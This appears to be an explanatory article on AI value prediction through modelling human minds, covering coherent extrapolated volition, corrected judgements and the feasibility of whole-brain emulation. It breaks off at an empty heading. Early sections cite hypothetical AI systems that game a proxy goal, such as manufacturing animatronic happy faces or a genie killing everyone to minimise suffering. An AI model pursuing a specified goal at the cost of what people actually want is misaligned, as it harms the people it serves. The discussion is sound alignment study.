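# Simulating Human Cognition to Predict Human Values

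## What it means to predict values by modelling the mind

Value prediction is an AI system's estimate of what a person or group values, including in cases they have never considered. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, propose basing this estimate on a model of how people think. The model might be a working computer copy of a particular brain, a short psychological theory with a few adjustable numbers, or a machine-learning system trained on examples of people's answers. Any running model that stands in for a particular human counts as a simulated person, however crude or detailed.

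Proponents of modelling the mind think that two simpler methods, giving an AI a list of what matters and letting it observe what people choose, fail for different reasons.

### The trouble with lists

The usual argument against a list of values is that a powerful system can push whatever the list omits to an extreme. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a suggestion that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later disowned, which was to train a simple program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a more intelligent system to maximise recognised happiness. That system would score highest by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Its goal includes the number of happy-looking things but not their size or moral worth, so it increases the number and lets everything else go to an extreme. Patching the goal doesn't fix this. If the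 programmers require real humans, the best plan is to drug people, and if they also forbid drugs, the next best is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

Broader moral principles seem to fail too. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an all-powerful, perfectly literal genie that will enforce one moral theory across the universe. If the theory is that suffering should be minimized, the genie painlessly kills everyone.

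*Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), raises a fair doubt about how much such stories prove: they show that a few people thinking briefly have not produced a watertight specification, but nobody knows what a thousand researchers would produce in a decade.

A less dramatic but probably better argument against lists is that most of the outcomes people care about have never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. No list would have included this. An AI that only picks the next song needs to know only a narrow range of tastes, but the more outcomes a system can bring about, the more of them it has to evaluate correctly, and some of those (new technologies,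 new kinds of catastrophe) have no precedent. Yet people easily make such predictions about one another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is quite sure that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from what the cousin must care about, such as health and bodily integrity, and what a scorpion would do to it. An AI with a model of the mind could in principle reason the same way.

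### Why choices are not enough

The standard illustration comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), one of the founding documents of this line of work. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky denies that a helper who knows this would help Fred by handing him box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

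An AI that sees only the request would naturally infer that Fred likes box A, and a hundred similar requests would only strengthen that inference. The AI has no separate estimate of what Fred believes. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example in which Ben takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. His choice is equally consistent with wanting anchovies and with wanting tuna but misreading the label. If the AI already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can conclude that he probably made a mistake.

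People's choices can conflict with their values even when their beliefs are true. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a fictional "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen by observing what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, so he keeps only small bags in the house. The pantry detects how fast he finishes them and orders larger bags, then more of them, until he is eating far more than he wants to, though he knows exactly what is in the bags. The pantry predicts his eating very well, and better data would improve that prediction without showing what he prefers. Kleinberg et al. argue that inferring preferences from behaviour requires some account of how preferences produce behaviour, much as a submarine's sonar needs the physics of sound in water to calculate a distance from an echo.

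They think such problems arise almost wherever algorithms learn from human behaviour. That may be right, but the size of the gap surely varies. De Font-Reaulx grants that Spotify predicts quite successfully which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, using little more than correlations across its users. People's choices are decent evidence of what they value when they choose often, know what they are getting and have nothing to regret.

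### Behaviour, values and idealised values

Predictions of a person's behaviour, values and idealised values are easy to confuse, but an AI could get any one of them right and the others wrong. Suppose, following de Font-Reaulx, that a man smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. A prediction of his behaviour is that he will buy cigarettes tonight. A prediction of his values is that he wants to smoke but wants even more to stay healthy. A prediction of his idealised values, meaning what he would value with more knowledge, more time to think or better reasoning, is that he would want to stop.

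Researchers commonly represent values with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It is a convenient device, and de Font-Reaulx objects that it throws away the most useful information. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A utility function can record that she ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated. It cannot record that she wants the vaccine *because* she wants to avoid the flu. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome *o* from its consequences instead:

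V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

In this formula, r(o) is the value the person places on *o* for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome *x*. Suppose having the flu counts as −100 for Miriam and staying well as 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. She places no value on the injection itself, so r is 0. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccine (0.04 × −100) and −10 without it (0.10 × −100), so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her.

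Separating beliefs from desires helps when Miriam is mistaken. If she has heard that the vaccine does nothing, she expects −10 whether or not she gets it, so getting it has a value of 0 to her and she stays at home. A utility function fitted to her choices records that 0 and provides no way to correct it. A model that stores her beliefs and desires separately can replace her mistaken probabilities with the true ones and recover the 6, as Fred's helper does with the diamond. However, this method derives values from other values, so it still needs a figure for everything Miriam cares about for its own sake, and the formula does not determine how many such things there are.

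It also leaves her basic desires unchanged, but reflection can do more than correct facts. Yudkowsky illustrates this by revealing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asking what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would pick up new moral views along the way. Different courses of education would lead him to write different code, so it is no longer obvious that there is one answer to predict.

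A more modest version of idealisation stays closer to everyday decisions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write D(X) for the choice that a person actually makes in circumstances X, and D\*(X) for the choice that the same person would make with all the information feasibly available at the time, a full grasp of the situation and careful thought. The error is the difference:

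ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Someone who takes every choice at face value assumes that ε is zero, while someone who designs a "nudge", such as enrolling all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, assumes that everybody errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues think both assumptions are too simple. They cite a savings programme in which workers first talked through their finances with a consultant. Of those who did, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. So even where economists were confident that people save too little, individuals who had thought about it came to different conclusions. A worker's decision after one conversation is still a choice, and may still contain errors. Ludwig and colleagues call for a better-grounded way to measure considered judgement.

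### Three kinds of model

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might work out a person's volition from a complete readout of their brain state or from an approximate model of their mind. Later proposals differ mostly in how much of the person they try to reproduce.

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the information processing of a particular brain. It is built from a scan of that brain, which has to include the connectome (the map of neurons and the connections between them). Operators then give the running model sights or questions, and it simulates the resulting brain activity and, through that, what the person would have said or done. The builders don't need a theory of what values are, so the emulation has no labels showing which parts of it represent the person's values. Someone still has to find those values in the model or ask the simulated person about them.

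A cognitive model is an explicit, compact account of how people perceive, remember, plan and choose. Researchers give the model a description of the situation and fit its parameters to a record of the person's choices. The model then returns probabilities for what the person will do next. If it treats beliefs and desires as separate quantities, it also estimates each, so researchers could use it to tell whether Ben likes anchovies or misread a label. However, the model can only find the kinds of error that researchers thought to include.

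A learned imitator uses examples of people's answers or choices, and the circumstances in which they made them, to predict the answer to a new question. It contains no explicit theory of how the answer arises. This works well for predicting behaviour. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that machine-learning algorithms can now predict bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty and a person's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models. It may not work for predicting values, though, because an imitator that has learned from Fred's requests will reproduce his request for box A.

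### Consulting a mind or building one

A simulated mind can be a source of information for an AI, or it can be the AI itself. Proposals for value prediction use it only in the first way, but the literature often discusses the two together. Bostrom uses the term "augmentation" for the strategy of starting with a creature that has decent motives and making it more intelligent, and a brain emulation is the obvious candidate. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites one author who thinks this is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. It also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who object that an emulated person would have very different abilities and live in a very different environment, and so might not stay as moral as the original.

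That worry is less serious when the emulation only answers questions, because someone can check or ignore a strange answer. But the worry remains, because if the simulation has changed the person, their answers will change too.

Consultation fits a different strategy, indirect normativity, which gives an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. The procedure might be "work out what Fred would want if he knew the facts, and do that". Getting the AI to do what Fred would want is a separate engineering problem from getting it to work out what that is. Soares observes that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, an AI could have an excellent model of human values and no inclination to act on it.

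### The alternatives

Many researchers would rather not model the mind. Written rules are attractive because anyone can read them and argue about them before the system runs. Even Muehlhauser and Helm, who expect rules to fail, conclude that a goal system must be explicit to be safe.

Another option is to ask people what they want. They know things about their own lives that no model has access to, and asking leaves the decision with them. Ludwig and colleagues favour something close to this, an algorithm that helps a person think through a choice and then lets them make it. The standard objection is that people report their own reasons badly. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained a preference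 they had never expressed. One cited the woman's smile, though the face he had actually chosen was solemn. But these were snap judgements about strangers, so they seem weak evidence that people are equally confused about whether they love their children.

Training on human feedback has been the most practical alternative to modelling the mind. In the version Everitt and colleagues describe, a person compares short video clips of a system's behaviour, and the system uses those comparisons to learn a reward function, which scores outcomes. People with no expertise can teach complicated behaviour this way. It also relies less on human rationality than inferring values from actions does, because people often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to act well themselves. Soares allows that a system with a bounded goal, such as "cure cancer and then await instruction", may need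 to understand only what its operators intend, not what they would want after long reflection. Training on feedback still involves some modelling of the mind, though, because a reward function learned from someone's ratings is a small model of that person's judgement, including its mistakes.

### From 2004 to language models

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. In 2012 Paul Christiano sketched a formal version of indirect normativity that relies on a simulated human, and two years later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the general idea to many more readers. But in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), Bostrom listed coherent extrapolated volition among the candidates for a first-best solution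 that might be very difficult to implement, and looked for easier alternatives. Attention then moved towards machine learning methods, and Taylor et al. (2016) included "robust human imitation", the training of systems to imitate people at difficult tasks, among eight research topics for the field. Small teams can now build learned imitators using language models, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing and which researchers can train further on records of human choices.

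## Deciding which values the model should predict

Before building a model of someone's mind, the builders have to decide what it should predict. The easiest target is what the person would say today. A harder one is what they would say if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly, and the hardest is what they would come to value after years of learning and reflection. The builders also have to decide whether to count one person's values or everyone's.

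Predicting present judgements has the advantage that anyone can check a prediction by asking the person. Yudkowsky objects that people's morals have improved a great deal and probably have further to go. An AI that served the prevailing opinions of the American South in 1800 would have protected slavery, and he suspects that some practice that seems harmless now will horrify our descendants in the same way. Present judgements also go wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as tiredness and haste, which are much easier to correct for.

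### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), describe a transplant surgeon who woke at 3 a.m. to learn that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. His choice was his raw judgement, and his corrected judgement is the one he would have made without the ignorance, confusion or bias.

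The idea has a precedent in American law. In the 1970s, Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans knew very little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they say confirmed this. They conclude that statistics can reveal what a population would believe under better conditions, as well as what it believes now.

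Their plan for kidneys starts by surveying the public and medical staff about which features of a patient should affect who gets one. In early results, the vast majority of participants ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost all accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant. They disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. The researchers then invent pairs of patients, each favoured by different features, and participants choose one of the two or flip a coin. The researchers use machine learning to fit a model to each participant's choices.

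So far this model predicts only raw judgements. To correct for ignorance, the researchers could give participants different amounts of information and measure how much their answers change. To look for confusion, they could describe each patient by three, six or nine features. If a participant puts great weight on a patient's drinking only when there are nine features, that is some evidence of confusion. To reduce bias, they could hide each patient's race. Because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal race, they should then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike get kidneys equally often.

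Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of these methods and that confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable sensitivity to context. For instance, having five children might count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

The researchers say the corrections only help people apply their own standards, since nearly everyone agrees that ignorance and bias spoil a judgement. This seems right about ignorance but less clearly so about bias. They leave out religion because *most* participants think it shouldn't matter. For the few who think it should, the correction imposes someone else's standard. That may well be the right policy for a hospital, but it is a moral decision, not just a way to remove errors.

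The proposal also leaves the decision to the surgeon. If the model agrees with him, he can be more confident, and if it disagrees, he has a reason to stop and think. The method doesn't require assuming how a correction will affect someone's decision. Cancer patients who join early drug trials often overestimate how much they will benefit. If they knew the true odds, some might withdraw, and others might join anyway.

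### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is far more ambitious. The AI combines its brain readout or approximate model of a person with everything else it knows to work out what the person would want after certain changes. It tries to approximate an ideal experiment on the mind itself, in which someone inserts new knowledge, has the person think for a year, or lets them grow for another fifty years, and then asks for their opinion. The AI doesn't have to run the whole experiment and needs only enough detail to estimate the result.

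In Yudkowsky's summary, the AI should find out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Someone who knows more is like Fred once he learns which box contains the diamond. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate contraption of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler method after another week of thought. Making people more who they wish they were means giving weight to their wishes about their own character. A fourth change, that people "had grown up farther together", adds their influence on one another.

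He defines three measures of how far to trust the result, and warns that they are provisional.

Spread is the unpredictability of what a person would want. If the best available model gives a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, that person's volition has some spread about bananas. The cause might be a fact that the AI doesn't know, a calculation too long to carry out, or true physical randomness.

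Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition. For example, someone might refuse a banana if given one but complain bitterly if not given one. Their volition is muddled even if the AI can predict both reactions perfectly.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous. A wish can be very distant without any spread, since an AI might be almost certain that Fred would end up wanting something that today's Fred could not understand.

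### Fred's wish to kill Steve

In Yudkowsky's main example of a medium-distance volition, Fred decides to murder Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An AI that had learned only to reproduce Fred's statements would repeat this explanation. An AI that took the explanation at face value would conclude that Fred cares about protecting others and believes that killing Steve would protect them.

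Yudkowsky then supposes that the AI can look inside Fred's mind. The history of Fred's mental states shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he made up his other reasons afterwards. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, which would not hate anyone. The AI predicts that Fred would eventually stop believing in celestial beings but would want more and more to be free of hatred. Finally, the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, and the modeled Fred rejects the plan and is horrified that he ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

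To get this far, the AI needs to know what caused Fred's decision, how his character would develop over many years, and how he would react to an emotional change he has never undergone. A very good record of what Fred says and does would not be enough.

But even complete knowledge of Fred's mind does not quite settle which of his values the model should predict. Fred has both the hatred and the wish to be rid of it, and the procedure favours the wish because Yudkowsky designed it to favour the person Fred would like to be. That rule is appealing in this case, but if Fred were instead ashamed of his scruples and wished he were more ruthless, it would seem to count in favour of the murder. Yudkowsky would still refuse to help, since he says there are things he would not do for people however coherently they wanted them, but that refusal comes from his own ethics and not from Fred's volition.

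### One person or everyone

Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate the whole of humanity. He thinks giving each person their own wish is a bad place to start, though it might turn out to be the best arrangement. The programmers would have to decide in advance how the separate wishes interact, and no individual's wish could later change the rules for everyone. A collective procedure could hand power over to individuals, but the reverse would be impossible.

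Infants raise another difficulty. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult. Yudkowsky suggests that if the AI extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind, it might produce a kind of super-infant. The expectation that babies will grow up into people like us is in their parents' minds.

One compromise would be to extrapolate the values of a small, admirable group, such as Nobel Prize winners. They would be much easier to scan than eight billion people and would probably disagree less. But someone has to pick the group, and Yudkowsky objects that programmers who write their own definition of wisdom into the search for leaders are taking over the world by proxy.

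His scheme weighs wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He is hopeful that the wishes would combine into a coherent result, because mutual hatreds, such as those between India and Pakistan, tend to cancel out while general goodwill does not. Still, he calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out selfish on reflection and vote to disenfranchise the rest. He won't rig the procedure to prevent this, though he would allow a human judge to reject the final result.

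He first proposed rules under which the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a decent reason not to destroy any. Within two days he had demoted these rules, because they might make the programmers' first version too hard to replace. That version is mainly meant to work out what humanity would like to replace it with, and the replacement might not involve extrapolation at all.

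However the AI combines people's wishes, it has to model how people affect one another, because nobody forms their moral views alone. A model that extrapolated each person separately would be inaccurate, and it would also leave out the social pressures that help to make people kinder. Including these influences makes the task much bigger, because the AI has to model friendships, arguments and changing fashions as well as individual minds. Yudkowsky thinks that social interaction is no more intractable than individual psychology, since in both cases the AI can only calculate a range of possibilities. That conclusion seems hasty, because if the model is wrong about what one person would say, it will also be wrong about everyone who would have listened to them.

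As a safeguard, he forbids the AI to guess. When spread and muddle are too great, it leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or carries out a controlled shutdown. Humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the programmers may try a few other reasonable definitions of "want" but may not force an answer.

Predicting the values of a whole population is in one respect easier than predicting an individual's. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition, though it cannot reliably predict any one person's answer. Such an AI might manage with cruder models, which would also reduce the risk of harm to simulated people.

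### Whether idealised values have a definite answer

The approach assumes there is a fact about what Fred would value after reflection. This assumption is fairly harmless for corrected judgements, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the judgement of an informed and impartial person as *evidence* of what is right, which allows it to be wrong sometimes. A popular view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, goes further and holds that what you should value is simply whatever an idealised version of you would value. On that view, nothing outside the idealising procedure could show that its result was wrong, so the choice of procedure matters a great deal.

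Critics doubt that there is a right choice, because people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods. If values were stored in one place, like a setting in a program, the builders could give Fred more knowledge and intelligence without changing his values, but they could also read his values directly. Idealisation is meant to make a person's mixed-up values consistent, so the builders have to decide which changes improve those values and which replace them.

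Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns nearly all of its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She thinks of it as brainwashing, but if she read it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Should the simulated version of her read it?

The builders could apply one standard to everybody, but the natural candidate, full information, has two problems. A being that knew everything relevant would need a mind so much bigger than ours that its opinions might mean nothing to us. It also couldn't work out from the facts alone how to weigh loyalty to a friend against fairness to strangers.

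Alternatively, they could let each person choose the procedure. This respects the altruist's own views, but her views about how to reflect may conflict or be bad. Some people would choose a procedure that protected their present opinions from any new evidence. Objecting that they wouldn't choose it if they were wiser appeals to an idealised self before anyone has settled how to idealise. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the procedure doesn't help either. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

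Yudkowsky says it is circular to define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser. He says you can instead ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the person you would become, and repeat until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity but makes the outcome depend on where you begin. He accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, and he doesn't mind which one we reach as long as it is a good place to live.

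Another argument is that even a fixed procedure might not converge. Whether an argument persuades people depends partly on their mood and what they have just read. Once it has persuaded them, it affects which later arguments they find convincing and whose company they seek. So if two copies of the same person considered the same arguments in a different order, their views might increasingly diverge. Spread is meant to measure this divergence, and the builders could estimate it by shuffling the arguments and rerunning the simulation. The critics worry that spread will be large almost everywhere beyond short distances, in which case an AI that refuses to guess will hardly ever act.

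Defenders have several replies. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, for example, argues that the outcome should not depend on who carries out the task. It calls this a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning that many different starting points would lead to similar outcomes. People could still differ on tastes such as chocolate or vanilla, because a rich enough universe has room for them to live differently. This is a prediction about long reflection, though, and nobody has been able to test it.

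Others accept that the answer is indefinite but deny that all answers are therefore equally good. Hardly any version of you, however the builders idealised you, would want to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks. If a thousand possible reflections lead to a thousand different futures, and you would much prefer every one of them to the present, picking one at random would be a very good outcome. Some defenders would also stop the idealisation early, because a person twice as intelligent as you who had thought for ten times as long might still give fairly stable answers, even if answers diverge as the AI applies ever more computing power.

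The critics are probably right that no procedure is uniquely correct. But that weakens the case for using extrapolation to choose the best possible future more than the case for using it to avoid disasters. It also matters less to someone who has no idea what they think about ethics, because they have less to lose by deferring to a simulated self than the altruist who might become an egoist. It's hard to see why she should accept the result just because it came from a version of her.

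### What each target demands of the model

To predict a person's present judgements, a model has to be accurate about questions like those the person already answers. A record of their past answers may be enough to build such a model.

A model of corrected judgements also has to capture how the person's answers change with more information, less pressure or fewer distractions. Researchers can create most of those conditions. They could let the surgeon sleep, give him the charts, ask him again and fit the model to his new answers.

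Predicting idealised values requires a model that stays accurate in situations the real person has never been in. No data exist on Fred after fifty more years of study, or on Fred without his hatred. The model has to reproduce the causes of his opinions well enough to predict how they would change, even as the simulated Fred becomes less like the man who supplied the data. Small mistakes can grow, because an error about which argument convinces him in the first year affects which arguments he looks for in the second. If two runs of the simulation end with different values, the builders can't tell from the runs alone whether Fred could have reached either set of values or whether the model is wrong about him.

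## Emulating a whole brain: requirements and progress

Whole-brain emulation is the most literal way to reproduce the causes of someone's opinions. It copies the brain, and the copy then produces the opinions.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a plan for emulating a human brain after a workshop in Oxford. They use "simulation" narrowly, for a model that gives the same outputs as the original by any means, whereas an emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't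 one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

### How good the copy has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom describe successive levels of achievement in brain emulation. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them. The next is a model that shows the general activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking, followed by one that behaves and learns like a human being but not like any particular person. An "individual brain emulation" is more similar to one particular brain than to any other, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The next level is an emulation that the person's acquaintances cannot tell from the original.

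Predicting Fred's values requires at least an individual emulation. A generic one would presumably want food, company and safety, but it would know nothing about Steve. Even the individual standard is rather weak, since an emulation could be more like Fred than like anyone else and still disagree with him about many things.

No emulation would match its original moment by moment, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave as the original might have with the same noise. That is enough to predict Fred's values as long as they don't depend on the noise.

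The plan also assumes scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail below which the builders can ignore everything. Engineers can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its chips. They can't do the equivalent for a turbulent fluid, because its smallest movements affect its largest. If the brain resembles the fluid at every level of detail, emulation is infeasible. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small events sometimes have large effects, but this doesn't show that the chemistry inside each neuron matters in the same way.

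### Preserving and scanning the tissue

Current methods of scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it require the person to be dead. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Scanners that work on living people are much too coarse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the resolution of functional MRI at 100,000 nanometres and the resolution needed to distinguish individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, at about 15. The memo relies on an AI model for many of its calculations, which are rough, but takes most of its underlying facts from Zanichelli and colleagues.

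Destroying the brain is a bigger drawback for value prediction than for most uses of emulation. If the simulated Fred says something surprising, nobody can ask the real one. The builders can compare the emulation only with what he said and did before he died.

The scan would also be enormous. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction there are 100,000 steps to the millimetre, so each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels:

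1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels per mm³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At one byte per voxel, that comes to 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, roughly what two bytes per voxel would produce. They report compression methods that shrink such images by up to 128 times. The builders might not need to keep the images, since the memo estimates that the wiring and its labels would fit into a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less. But they would need the images again if they later found that they had extracted the wrong information.

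Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so different receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals, look alike. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in an absorbent polymer like the one in nappies, and the tissue swells to about twenty times its original size. The synapses are then visible under an ordinary light microscope, and fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins. According to the memo, technicians can mark four to six kinds of protein in one pass and up to twenty with repeated staining. They have to choose which ones to mark, and they can't scan Fred again if they leave out a receptor that turns out to affect how strongly he wants things.

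Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain vary widely. According to the memo, it would take 190,000 microscope-years and around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. The memo's figures for expansion microscopy are 16,000 microscope-years and perhaps $4 billion, but only if engineers can combine the best method of preparing tissue with much faster microscopes, which so far lack the resolution. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, scales up from the mouse in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) and estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each further one. At those prices, scanning everyone to extrapolate humanity's volition would be unaffordable.

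### Reconstructing the wiring

Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two into one. People correct these errors, and this has been the slowest part of the work. A fruit fly neuron takes a proofreader about 20 minutes, and a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours.

The first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, for the worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, but for rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to reduce the total cost to one cent per neuron. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has scanned at the resolution needed for a wiring diagram is a cubic millimetre of cortex, and proofreaders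 have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Automation may solve much of this. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for taking the images. Schons read that and thought brain emulation was absurd. He has since changed his mind, partly because of PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins. Schons now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

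Wiring errors probably do the most damage to what distinguishes one person from another. The memo argues that most differences between people lie in their wiring, because a lifetime of experience leaves marks that nobody could infer from genes or from other people's brains. If so, a careless reconstruction of Fred's brain might still be recognisably human but lack his attachments to particular people and the memories behind them.

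### Working out how neurons behave

A wiring diagram does not show how much input makes a neuron fire or how quickly it recovers. It gives only a rough indication of each synapse's strength, and electron microscope images often don't make clear whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers prefer to determine these properties by recording activity in the living brain and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way.

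Researchers are a long way from having enough recordings of neural activity to emulate a whole brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein lights up when a neuron is active. This is usually too slow to show individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons send. Recordings of single neurons in humans come only from patients and cover tiny volumes of the brain.

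To emulate a human brain, builders would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They propose to learn how structure relates to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. This seems the only realistic plan, though a rule that works for the neurons a fish uses to swim may not work for those involved in human guilt or ambition.

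Many chemical signals act outside the brain's wiring. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin alter how groups of neurons respond, and hormones and short proteins called neuropeptides have similar effects. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain and have sensors for only a few. Most brain models leave neuromodulation out. That may not matter much in a model of early vision, but these chemicals are heavily involved in motivation, anxiety and affection. A model without them could reproduce what Fred knows about Steve much better than how Fred feels about him.

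Learning is even harder to emulate. The memo separates the way neurons pass on signals, over milliseconds to seconds, from the rules by which their connections change over hours and days. Signalling seems fairly robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for change seem more delicate. Benzodiazepines impair memory, some antidepressants alter emotional responses, lack of sleep disrupts learning, and a single small genetic difference measurably affects cognitive style. The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would be like someone on a long course of drugs, recognisably the same person but with changed moods, learning and personality.

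Most existing models avoid the problem by keeping their connections fixed. According to the memo, a fixed model should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That might be long enough to ask Fred which box he wants, but a simulated person who can't form new memories can't spend a year studying ethics, because he would forget the first argument before he reached the second. A model with slightly wrong rules may be more dangerous than a fixed one, because it could seem perfectly normal on the first day and later arrive at values Fred would never have reached.

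To find the rules, researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure how they change. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a head. But the rules are probably similar enough from person to person that most of this would be a one-off expense.

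### Running the model

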